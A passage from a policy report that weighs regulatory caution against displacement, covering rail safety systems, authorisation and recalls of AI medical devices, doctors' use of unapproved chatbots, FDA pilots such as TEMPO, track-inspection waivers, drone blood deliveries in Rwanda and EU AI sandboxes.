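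In a simple comparison with earlier years, the effects of bad weather or a long-term trend can look like effects of the attacks. In a 2009 study, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. They attributed 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001 to the attacks, nearly three times Gigerenzer's estimate for roughly the same period, and as many as 2,300 in total.

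The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and so is its cause. Jenny Su and colleagues argued, also in 2009, that the extra deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and came from worse driving under stress, including more driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. If they are right, some of these deaths would have happened even if nobody had switched from planes to cars.

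Late certification is more like a safety rule than like fear after a terrorist attack, so another study by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, from 2007, is more relevant. American airports began screening all checked baggage at different times, which let the researchers compare airports before and after the change. Screening cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent, and they estimated that the resulting switch to driving, a riskier way to travel, caused more than 100 road deaths.

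Passengers noticed the queues, though, and could drive instead. A passenger on a German train doesn't notice that the line lacks ETCS, because the train runs anyway. The delay in installing it could push people onto the road only indirectly, through fewer trains, slower journeys or higher fares. The European auditors say that slow deployment "may" make rail less competitive with road haulage, but they didn't measure this.

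Rail caution can have a different effect when it disrupts passengers' journeys. In October 2000 a cracked rail derailed a train at Hatfield in England, killing four people. The company that owned the tracks then imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions while it looked for other cracks. Passenger numbers fell for months, and some of those people presumably drove instead.

In the autumn of 2015, several American railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers in January, when running without PTC would become illegal. Congress extended the deadline in October. Americans were travelling about 30 billion passenger-kilometres a year on commuter and intercity trains. If all those trains had stopped and half the passengers had driven, Savage's rates imply about five extra deaths a month. Two months of that would have killed about as many people as the preventable crashes did over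 the next five years. Enforcing the safety rule on time could therefore have moved passengers onto the roads, which the delay did not do.

No known study shows that slow certification of railway technology has moved travellers or freight to the road. The rail evidence shows delay and, in the American case, deaths, while a shift to road is plausible but unmeasured. A researcher could start with the line between Mattstetten and Rothrist in Switzerland, where ETCS helped cut the journey from Zurich to Bern from 70 minutes to under an hour. If car traffic between the two cities fell afterwards, countries that postponed similar projects probably kept some people driving. The line was also new, so it would be hard to separate the signalling's effect on passenger numbers from the track's.

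## AI in medicine: authorised devices and unapproved chatbots

Medicine has two AI markets. Companies need a regulator's authorisation to sell hospitals specialised AI products, mostly programs that help read scans. Meanwhile, anyone can use a general chatbot that no regulator has checked for medical work. A doctor can get a chatbot's opinion on a rash on a phone in under a minute, whereas a train driver who wants an AI obstacle detector has to wait for the railway to install one.

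### How many AI devices regulators have authorised

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, counted 1,614 devices on it as of 4 September 2026, of which 1,230 (76 percent) are for radiology. The agency authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

Nearly all FDA-authorised AI medical devices took the easier 510(k) route. Of the 1,614 devices Mesko counts in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on sale, and 21 through full premarket approval. According to Mesko, none uses generative AI or a language model. A hospital that insists on FDA-authorised AI can therefore buy software that reads scans but not a chatbot.

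The list is a rough guide. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA does not present it as exhaustive and sometimes adds older devices. The same product can also appear more than once.

Europe has no official equivalent. The European Commission is building a public register of medical devices called Eudamed, but had not yet filled it when *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* was published. The nearest figure comes from the Health AI Register, a database of radiology products that relies on information from vendors. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* found 222 products there in August 2024, of which 213 had a CE mark.

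Comparing those 213 products with the FDA's 1,230 radiology devices would exaggerate the gap. The European figure is two years older, covers only products whose makers are in the database, and leaves out much of the hardware on the American list, such as portable MRI scanners with built-in AI.

A country may have few authorised AI devices for reasons other than caution. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* found 125 AI devices on Australia's register and 1,357 on the FDA's, but Australia's market may be too small for many companies to bother applying.

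### Which market got them first

*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2021), by Muehlematter and colleagues, identified 222 AI devices approved in the United States and 240 approved in Europe between 2015 and 2020. Of the 124 approved in both, 80 were approved in Europe first. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that Europe's less rigorous evaluation may explain the earlier European approvals, which fits the record of heart and orthopaedic devices from before 2021.

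Then far fewer new products entered the European market. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) studied 173 radiology AI products that had a CE mark in March 2023, and found that 44 had entered the market in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 4 in 2022. They attribute the fall to the MDR, the EU's stricter device regulation, and to a crowded market that had made investors less keen. Some companies may also have hurried to get certificates under the old rules, which would have raised the 2020 figure and lowered the later ones.

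If companies had taken the missing products to America instead, FDA authorisations should have jumped, but Mesko's yearly counts show no jump. The FDA authorised 65 AI devices in 2018, 114 in 2020 and 163 in 2022, so the annual number rose by 49 in the two years before the European slump and by another 49 in the two years during it. These totals give no sign of a large shift of launches from Europe to the United States, though they could miss a small one, and some of the products were probably on sale in both places already.

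The newest comparison covers only intensive care. In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) found 36 AI devices made for intensive care units, of which 27 were on the American market, 15 on the European market and only six on both. Apart from one product from 2008, American authorisations started in 2018 and European ones in 2021.

The United States seems to be ahead in this field, but Freyer and colleagues had to find most of the Europe-only products through web searches and may have missed some. Some products also reach Europe first. For example, PMcardio, a program that interprets heart recordings, has a European certificate but only a special designation, not approval, in the United States. Only six devices are on both markets, which is too few to show which market usually comes first.

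Freyer and colleagues also doubt that more authorised products would do much to increase the use of AI in intensive care, where staff already face too many alarms. Hospitals record data in different ways, so a model that works in one may fail in another, and its accuracy can decline as patients and practices change. Faster certification would not lead a hospital with these problems to adopt AI much sooner. Freyer and colleagues say that a hospital needs no authorisation in either region for a model that it builds and uses only in-house.

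### The evidence behind a clearance

Authorisation doesn't mean anyone has shown that a device helps patients. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices (56 percent) when the FDA cleared them. Ordóñez, who worked on a more recent study of the trials behind these devices, told AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*) that "clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end". A third of the radiology trials had excluded pregnant patients.

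European buyers were in a similar position. In a 2020 review, 36 percent of CE-marked radiology products had at least one peer-reviewed study behind them. In Antonissen and colleagues' 2023 review, the share was 66 percent. Among the 85 products present in both years, it rose from 39 to 81 percent.

Evidence did accumulate after these products went on sale, as supporters of early adoption would expect, but it was mostly about accuracy. Only about a quarter of the newer papers examined whether the software changed a doctor's decisions, a patient's health or a hospital's costs. Fewer than half were independent of the vendor, and 16 percent were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. A test on stored scans is what Gans calls lab learning. Researchers could have run many of these tests before any hospital bought the product, so the papers don't show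 that hospitals had to use the software to produce this evidence.

Looking only at the 85 surviving products may also make the trend seem better than it was. Most of the 15 that dropped out had left the market or the register, and products without evidence may have been more likely to leave.

### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall records in November 2024. They found recalls for 60 devices (6.3 percent). The share with a recall was 3.4 percent within a year of clearance and 8.2 percent within five years.

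In the same study, 43 percent of 182 recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recalls, not of devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall notice with a device as one event, so a single device could contribute many, and the 60 recalled devices averaged three each. Still, the figure suggests that when AI devices fail, they tend to fail early, before hospitals have much experience with them.

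Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delayed or lost functions for another 44. Well over half the recalls were still open when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. That is a poor result on one of the measures of caution, how long it takes to correct a failure.

Lee and colleagues also looked for features linked to recalls. They used the FDA's summaries to sort devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Because recalls are uncommon, these ratios roughly show how many times as likely a recall was.

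The link with validation makes sense, since a clinical test could catch an error before sale. But a company may have run tests that the FDA's summary leaves out. Devices cleared without clinical tests may also differ in other ways that the study could not adjust for.

The result for public companies is harder to interpret. They made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events and 99 percent of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Public companies may instead sell far more units, so more people can notice a fault. The study adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty but not for the number of units in use. Public companies may also collect complaints more systematically, as Tesla does with crash data.

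The recalls don't suggest that established companies are careful and newcomers reckless. The companies with most of the recalls had gone through the FDA's process, and many of their products had done so without any reported test on patients or patient data. A recall doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed, and the study gives no estimate of how many were.

### Swedish doctors and ChatGPT

The best description of what doctors do with unapproved tools comes from Sweden, where the European device rules apply. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed a survey that a polling company ran between December 2023 and January 2024. Of the 557 doctors invited, all of whom already used AI at work, 357 (64 percent) completed the survey, and each received about $148.

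The researchers asked the doctors open-ended questions about how AI had changed their work, how it could make their work easier, what had influenced their decision to use it and what stood in the way. They did not ask about unapproved tools. While sorting the answers, they noticed that doctors were describing tools that no hospital had bought and no one had certified, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They then restarted the analysis to study this use.

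The study therefore can't say how common the practice is. The survey excluded doctors who didn't use AI, doctors with an interest in technology were probably likelier to reply, and Petersson and colleagues did not count how many respondents mentioned unapproved tools. What they offer is a list of purposes:

- *Clinical decisions.* Doctors asked ChatGPT for possible diagnoses in rare or confusing cases. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results after removing identifying details.
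- *Administration.* One doctor pasted in complex radiology reports and had ChatGPT turn them into letters that patients could understand.
- *Research and learning.* Doctors used it to keep up with studies in their field.
- *Curiosity.* Some wanted to see how good the answers were, and several had programmed their own tools.

Under the MDR, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device and needs an assessment before clinical use. ChatGPT has not had this assessment. Petersson and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT for a diagnosis breaches both the regulation and the hospital's rules, and that it is unclear whether using it for letters and literature searches is allowed.

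Device law depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer claims. A small company that sells a diagnostic program must get it certified, but a general chatbot, like the wellness software Svempe described, needs no CE mark even if doctors ask it the same questions. Similarly, carmakers can sell Level 2 systems without the approval that Level 3 requires. In both cases, the user takes on the responsibility that certification would have placed partly on the seller.

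### How many clinicians use unapproved AI

American surveys do give rates, but the rates depend a great deal on the question.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 providers and administrators | Had used an unapproved AI tool at work | 17 percent |
| Black Book, December 2025 | 136 frontline staff | Used generic AI tools for work at least monthly | 58 percent |
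| Bagla, August–September 2025 | 54 clinicians at one hospital | Used AI in clinical work, with no endorsement from the hospital | 67 percent |
| American Medical Association, 2024 | 1,183 doctors | Used AI, approved or not | 66 percent |

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports that 17 percent of the healthcare professionals surveyed admitted using an unapproved AI tool, and another 40 percent had come across one at work but not used it. Wolters Kluwer (2026) rounded the 17 percent up to "nearly 20%" in its news release. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that one in ten respondents had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care.

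Wolters Kluwer sells a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, and advertises it at the end of the report, so the company gains if hospital managers worry about free chatbots. In one place the report labels $7.42 million as the average cost of an *AI* security breach in healthcare, although its own text gives this as the average for healthcare security breaches generally. The 17 percent figure is probably not inflated, since staff have little reason to confess to rule-breaking they haven't done, and it may be too low.

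*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, 2026) is a survey, independent of any seller, of all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta. Of the 70, 54 replied, including 45 doctors. The hospital had not endorsed any AI for clinical work, yet 36 of the 54 used it. Of those 36, 31 had asked it for possible diagnoses and 31 for help choosing tests or treatment. Most of the 36 used it in fewer than a quarter of cases.

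These clinicians chose their tools more carefully than the word "shadow" suggests. Twenty-eight used OpenEvidence, an AI service for American clinicians that draws on medical journals and guidelines, and only four mainly used ChatGPT. Bagla had expected younger clinicians to use AI more. In the survey, 80 percent of those aged 35 or under used it, compared with 59 percent of the older group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 54 respondents, the survey could easily miss a real difference.

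"Not endorsed" is also weaker than "forbidden". Some of the gap between Bagla's 67 percent and Wolters Kluwer's 17 percent probably comes from clinicians who would not call a medical reference tool unauthorised if their hospital has no rule about it. The Black Book figure of 58 percent, reported in Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI's allure drives some users into the shadows* (2026), may include approved use, because it would count staff who use Microsoft's Copilot even if their hospital has approved it.

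### A less cautious user inside a cautious hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an authorised scan reader, while one of its doctors uses a free chatbot at home and on the ward. The hospital knows which scans the authorised program has read and can check them later. If the maker finds a fault, it issues a recall that tells the hospital which device is affected. Lee and colleagues could count 182 recall events because makers issue these recalls.

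None of this applies to the chatbot. The hospital has not tested it on its own patients. The questions and answers are stored in a personal account that the hospital can't search, so if a patient is harmed, reviewers may not find out that a chatbot was used in the decision. A doctor who reports a bad answer through the hospital's incident system has to admit to using the tool. The chatbot's developer may change the model at any time without telling the hospital. Asha Palmer, a compliance executive at the technology firm Skillsoft, told Managed Healthcare Executive that developers of free tools have no legal duty to be transparent with customers who don't pay.

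By the measures of caution used here, the doctor with the chatbot is therefore the less cautious actor on evidence before use and monitoring afterwards. But doctors also face consequences for harm, since they can lose their licence or be sued over a wrong diagnosis, whatever its source, and this gives them a reason to check the chatbot's answers. Petersson and colleagues think this incentive is weak in practice, because the benefits are immediate while oversight is limited and accountability diffuse. They expect much of the legal and security risk to fall on the hospital.

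A doctor who uses an unapproved chatbot does so without the testing and record-keeping that the institution would have applied to an approved tool. This counts as displacement only if the doctor would have used an approved tool had one been available.

### Whether an approved tool would replace the chatbot

Suppose a hospital with 100 clinicians is waiting for a certified AI assistant that 80 of them would use, and 60 use public chatbots in the meantime. If 40 of those 60 would give up their chatbots for the approved tool, the displacement share is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. If only 8 would, the share is 10 percent, and the other 52 would keep using public chatbots whether the hospital waited or not. These numbers are invented, and the surveys can't provide real ones because none of them followed a hospital before and after it supplied an approved tool.

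In the Wolters Kluwer survey, almost half of those who had used unapproved tools wanted a faster workflow, and one in three said there was no approved tool or the approved one lacked a function they needed. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), an article about the same survey, gives the main reasons for care providers alone: 45 percent wanted to work faster, 26 percent were curious or experimenting, and 24 percent found the unapproved tool better than the approved ones.

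That last group already had approved tools and used something else. The curious would probably have tried a chatbot anyway, but the people who wanted to work faster might not have if an approved tool had saved them as much time. These percentages also rest on very few people. About 15 percent of the 256 providers, or roughly 38, admitted using an unapproved tool, so the 24 percent who preferred its functions are about nine people.

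Nineteen percent of the administrators in the survey had used unapproved tools, slightly more than the providers. This is a stronger hint that the slow certification of medical AI isn't the main reason for unapproved use. People who write budgets or schedule staff generally don't need a certified medical device, so if slow certification were the main reason, unapproved use should be much more common among the people who treat patients.

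Unapproved use in medicine also resembles the chatbot use that spread through most kinds of work over the same period. Bagla cites a Pew survey in which the share of employed Americans who used ChatGPT for their jobs rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2025. The American Medical Association found that the share of doctors using AI, mostly for documentation, rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024.

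The timing supports the same conclusion. The Swedish doctors were describing their use of ChatGPT about a year after its release. Certification takes about 22 months, according to MedTech Europe's figures, so even if OpenAI had applied on the day it launched ChatGPT, the doctors would probably have been using it before it was certified. A standard written in advance might have shortened the process, but nobody in 2022 could have written one for a product that hardly anyone had seen.

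Petersson and colleagues disagree with much of this. They argue that doctors use unapproved tools mainly to make up for the lack of approved ones, and that banning the unapproved tools could drive more doctors to use them in secret. The doctors' answers do describe gaps in what their hospitals provide, such as help with difficult diagnoses. However, the survey didn't ask whether they would switch to an approved tool. No one who wanted better administrative tools mentioned formal approval, as Petersson and colleagues note, so those doctors may not be waiting for it.

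In Atlanta, seven of the 18 clinicians who did not use AI said one reason was that the hospital had not made it available or endorsed it. An approved tool might have led some of these seven, who were following the policy, to use AI. In the break-even calculation, they belong to the fraction 1 − d, whose patients get the usual care. Fourteen of the 18 non-users preferred other resources, such as PubMed, a database of medical papers.

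The surveys suggest that some unapproved use is displacement but much of it is not. Wolters Kluwer's one in three is the closest thing to an estimate, but it can't serve as d because it is a share of the people who use unapproved tools. It also mixes people who had no approved tool with people who disliked the one they had. A hospital group could get a much better estimate by introducing an approved assistant at some of its sites a year before the others and surveying staff anonymously at all of them. Network records of visits to public chatbots would help, although they would miss anyone using a phone's own connection.

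A missing standard isn't always the obstacle. A hospital that wants records of what its staff ask a chatbot can buy a business version and negotiate for those records. Palmer expects paying customers to be able to get transparent answers from vendors.

### Harm to patients

Petersson and colleagues (2026) say that no empirical studies specifically examine the benefits and risks of unapproved AI in healthcare. The evidence that it helps or harms patients is therefore indirect.

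The lack of studies is weak evidence of how much harm there is. Researchers who study faulty devices can start from recall notices and adverse event reports, but a hospital has no list of the patients whose doctors consulted a chatbot, so researchers would have to ask the doctors.

The closest the surveys come to recording a breach is in privacy. Among the frontline staff in the Black Book survey who used generic AI tools, 17 percent said they sometimes or often included information that identified a patient, and another 27 percent said they rarely did. Together that is nearly half of the users, but the sample was only about 80 people. Sending a patient's details to an outside company may break the law even if it causes no further harm, and the survey doesn't show what happened to the data.

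Unapproved chatbots could increase or reduce clinical harm. Language models make things up at a rate of between 3 and 27 percent, according to 2024 World Health Organization guidance cited by Baser, though newer models may do better. A false answer hurts a patient only if the doctor acts on it. A chatbot may also suggest a rare disease that a tired doctor had not considered. If that happens often enough, l is below b, and patients whose doctors use unapproved tools are better off than those whose doctors follow the rules.

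The Swedish doctors worried that AI could lead to a loss of skill in the long term, a risk that approved chatbots would also carry. One feared that younger colleagues would rely on AI, never build up clinical experience, and eventually might be unable to make decisions without it.

A doctor with a personal chatbot account may be using the same language model that the hospital would eventually license, and it would make the same mistakes in either place. The difference in risk then comes from what the hospital would add: protection for patients' data, training in when to distrust the answers, and a record that lets someone notice the mistakes. Nobody has measured how much harm those additions prevent, so a hospital can't tell whether its doctors' unapproved chatbots are a serious danger to patients or mainly a legal problem.

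## Supervised use before a standard exists: pilots, waivers and early access

A hospital that can't tell whether its doctors' chatbots are dangerous can let some doctors use an approved tool, record what happens to their patients and stop if the results are bad. This avoids both banning chatbots and ignoring their use. Regulators have set up similar programmes for medical software, railway track and other technologies. These allow a limited group to start before the standard or the usual authorisation exists, as long as somebody monitors the use.

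In the break-even calculation, such a programme should reduce d, the displacement share, because it gives people who would have gone elsewhere a lawful way to start. It can also measure e, the risk when a careful actor adopts early, but only if someone collects data that allow a comparison.

### Certifying the company instead of the product

The FDA began its software precertification pilot in 2017 because companies update software every few weeks, while the agency reviews a device as if it were finished. Under the plan, the FDA would examine how a company develops, tests and monitors its software. A company that passed could sell lower-risk products after a shortened review or no review, and would then report how they performed. More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA picked nine, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche.

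No company ever sold a product under the pilot's new procedure. American law requires the FDA to judge devices rather than companies, so the agency could only test the procedure alongside ordinary reviews, and the participants had few suitable products to submit. When the FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, after five years, there was almost no evidence on whether a well-run company's software is safe enough to skip review. The useful finding was the FDA's conclusion that the idea would need new legislation.

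### Approving changes in advance

A second, narrower experiment lasted. A company that wants to retrain its scan-reading software normally has to apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the change in its first application, along with the tests the new version must pass and the risks the change might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change later without a new application.

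For example, a company might plan to extend its reader to a new brand of scanner and specify the test images and minimum accuracy in advance. Only a version that passed could go straight to hospitals.

The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Congress authorised them in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider specified at the first assessment don't trigger a new one. Unlike Europe's exemption for unchanged older designs, this approach doesn't discourage companies from improving a product.

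The plans are therefore an example of supervised use becoming a rule. They taught outsiders less about safety because companies keep most of the test results for each change in their own files.

### What the FDA asked about generative AI

Both programmes assume that a reviewer can establish how the software will behave. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and there are too many possible questions to test them all. The FDA has no policy specific to such products, although MedTech Dive reports that the agency's digital health advisory committee discussed them in 2024 and considered digital mental health devices in 2025.

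On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, summarises the 26 questions and the ideas behind them. The FDA would place each function on two scales. One describes whether the software gives information, recommends an action, acts under a clinician's supervision or acts alone. The other describes how bad it would be to rely on a wrong answer. A program that explains a leaflet about hay fever would rank low on both scales, and one that changes insulin doses by itself would rank high on both.

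The FDA is considering an approach to evaluating devices before sale that is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated" (quoted by RAPS). A device would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then have to perform well in something closer to practice, which could involve old patient records, actors playing patients, a prospective study or a "shadow deployment", where the software runs on real cases but doesn't affect anyone's care. Much of this is what Gans calls lab learning, so a hospital or developer could do it now without putting patients at risk.

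The boldest idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated testing and clinicians reviewing samples of the output. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this trade in guidance on other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The stent research partly supports the idea, but only if monitoring after sale is as informative as a trial. The record for AI devices is poor so far, with more than half of the recalls still open when Lee and colleagues' study ended.

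The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a poorly set framework "in either direction" could delay patients' access, chill investment or cede American leadership to countries with more appropriate rules. This is the displacement claim applied to countries. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, among others. The best support for its warning is what device companies have said about Europe since 2021.

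Others focused more on who should be liable for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the telehealth lobby group ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be accountable, and asked for change plans and for sandboxes run jointly by federal and state authorities. If doctors remain liable, the company that knows most about the model's failures has less reason to prevent them.

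Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states, not the FDA, license doctors, so treating a chatbot like a junior doctor could start a dispute over who supervises it.

Covington thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away if generative AI follows the same path as the change plans, which took almost five years to go from first use to final guidance. In the earlier hospital scan example, a wait that long passes the break-even point even at the slower rate of displacement.

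### Reaching patients before authorisation

The FDA has not held back all generative AI in the meantime. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot depends on ACCESS, a ten-year programme in which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for managing chronic illness according to how patients fare. Medicare is already extending ACCESS to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

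Normally, a device for treating these illnesses needs FDA authorisation for that use. In its official notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA invites manufacturers to ask it not to enforce certain rules, including premarket authorisation, the rules for experimental devices, and the federal requirements for informed consent and ethics board review.

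The waiver applies only inside ACCESS, for outpatient care that a clinician supervises, and the FDA excludes devices with a potential for serious risk. It expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of illness. It asks applicants for:

- evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients
- a plan for collecting and reporting data from real use
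- performance goals and a statistical plan for measuring patients' outcomes
- interim reports on harms and new risks, for example every six months
- a date for applying for ordinary authorisation

The FDA chose the first company in July 2026, and three more followed.

| Company | Product | Illness | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Turns glucose readings into guidance, using AI |
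| Cadence | HypertensionOS | High blood pressure | Helps clinicians adjust medication |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Depression and anxiety | Gives talking therapy by phone through an AI voice |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Depression and anxiety | Smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication |

Unpacked is the boldest of the four. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes it in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* as apparently the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot. Limbic planned to start on 27 August 2026. According to City AM, clinicians review the content of each patient's sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over the treatment.

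The pilot seems to be drawing some AI towards supervision. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said the feature needed no premarket submission, MedTech Dive reports. Dexcom's TEMPO product makes medical claims, and the FDA will see the results. There is also a small hint of movement between countries, since Limbic is based in London and the pilot is for American manufacturers. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company qualifies if it has an American legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered American site.

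It is too early for results. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). In its notice, the agency asks for performance goals but doesn't require a comparison group. This is a serious gap for depression, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without treatment. If 45 of 100 patients got better using Unpacked, we couldn't tell whether it helped without knowing whether 30 or 45 would have got better anyway. Medicare will publish outcomes for each organisation, adjusted for how ill its patients were, so researchers may be able to compare organisations that use TEMPO devices with those that don't. Innolitics found seven peer-reviewed papers by Limbic but little published on study design by the other three.

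Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, doubts that the FDA may legally let one company sell without authorisation while requiring it of a similar company outside the pilot. She also notes that the agency had recently insisted that uncleared blood pressure products offer no assurance of safety, and then made high blood pressure one of the conditions the pilot covers. The FDA could reply that under the pilot a clinician supervises the patient and the agency gets the data, but a rival outside it with a similar product still has to pay for a full application.

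### Machines that inspect railway track

American rules require railways to inspect busy main lines by eye, usually twice a week, with an inspector walking the track or driving slowly along it. Since 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has let several freight railways, starting with BNSF, test an alternative in which lasers and cameras on a moving train measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their height.

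BNSF sensibly ran the machines alongside the usual visual inspections first, then reduced the visual inspections in steps while the regulator followed the results. It reported that the machines found far more track geometry faults than people had, and that frequent measurement left fewer of these faults in place. This is good evidence about geometry faults because both methods covered the same rails. The tests could hardly show whether derailments became rarer, because derailments on a few routes are too infrequent to reveal a change.

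The union that represents track workers, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, doesn't oppose the machines, but it objects to using them in place of inspectors. It argues that the machines can detect only 6 of the 23 kinds of defect that inspectors look for. A laser that measures the gap between rails can't detect a blocked drain or a loose bolt. The railways answer that people can concentrate on such problems if machines do the measuring. Each side has a stake, since fewer inspections mean lower costs for the railways and fewer jobs for the union's members. But their claims are compatible, and both suggest keeping some visual inspections.

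In 2022 the FRA refused to let BNSF extend its waiver to more routes. A federal appeals court found the refusal arbitrary the following year. The railways' trade association then asked for a national waiver that would cut visual inspections to twice a month and allow up to three days to repair some defects. In December 2025 the FRA granted a more cautious version that requires visual inspections at least once a week and repairs within a day.

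### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

In August 2016, the first general American rules for small commercial drones took effect. They required the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the regulator granted a waiver. The rules were of little use to Zipline, a Californian company that wanted to deliver medical supplies with small drones that fly tens of kilometres. That October, it started delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda under a contract with the Rwandan government.

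Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues measured the results of drone delivery in a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, using 12,733 orders for blood products at 20 Rwandan health facilities between 2017 and 2019. Drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, 79 minutes less than the road journey based on estimated driving times and 98 minutes less based on Google Maps. Facilities also threw away about seven fewer expired units a month, a 67 percent reduction after a year, because they could keep less blood in stock.

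The road times are estimates because the study didn't time vans on the same routes, and it didn't measure patient survival. The drop in waste is better supported because it comes from records before and after deliveries began. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which a new technology clearly went abroad while the rules in its home country were unfinished, and researchers measured a benefit in the place that adopted it.

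Rwanda's use of drones to deliver blood fits the displacement claim only in part. Rwanda was not careless, since its government approved one operator for one purpose over countryside with little air traffic, much like a supervised pilot. Its need was also greater, because blood reaches most American hospitals quickly by road. Rwandan patients would have gained from the drones whatever the American rules had been. Any harm from American caution fell on remote American clinics that went without the drones.

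Zipline began US deliveries in 2020, for a hospital group in North Carolina, under an emergency pandemic waiver. It received an air carrier certificate in 2022, after years of flights. The American regulator didn't propose a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight until August 2025, almost nine years after Zipline's first delivery in Rwanda.

### Sandboxes in every EU state

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. In a sandbox, a company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time. The authority advises on how the law applies and can stop the test if it can't reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the plan and the advice in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the company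 receives a report on what it did, and assessors must take that report into account.

Advice from officials could help the manufacturer in Kilian and colleagues' interviews that didn't know which validation methods an assessor would accept. Unlike a harmonised standard, the advice concerns one product and doesn't need agreement among hundreds of experts. However, officials can advise only so many companies at a time.

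Spain started its sandbox pilot before it had to. It admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and the Spanish AI agency published guides for other companies based on lessons from the pilot. The guides may be the most useful result so far for anyone outside the sandbox, because the authorities can publish a participant's own report only if the company agrees.

The evidence from finance is better. Britain opened a regulatory sandbox for financial companies in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. Unclear rules burden firms short of money most, as Stern found with medical devices, so a sandbox probably helps the companies that need it most. But the sandbox study measured investment and doesn't show whether customers were safer.

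### Giving defenders a head start

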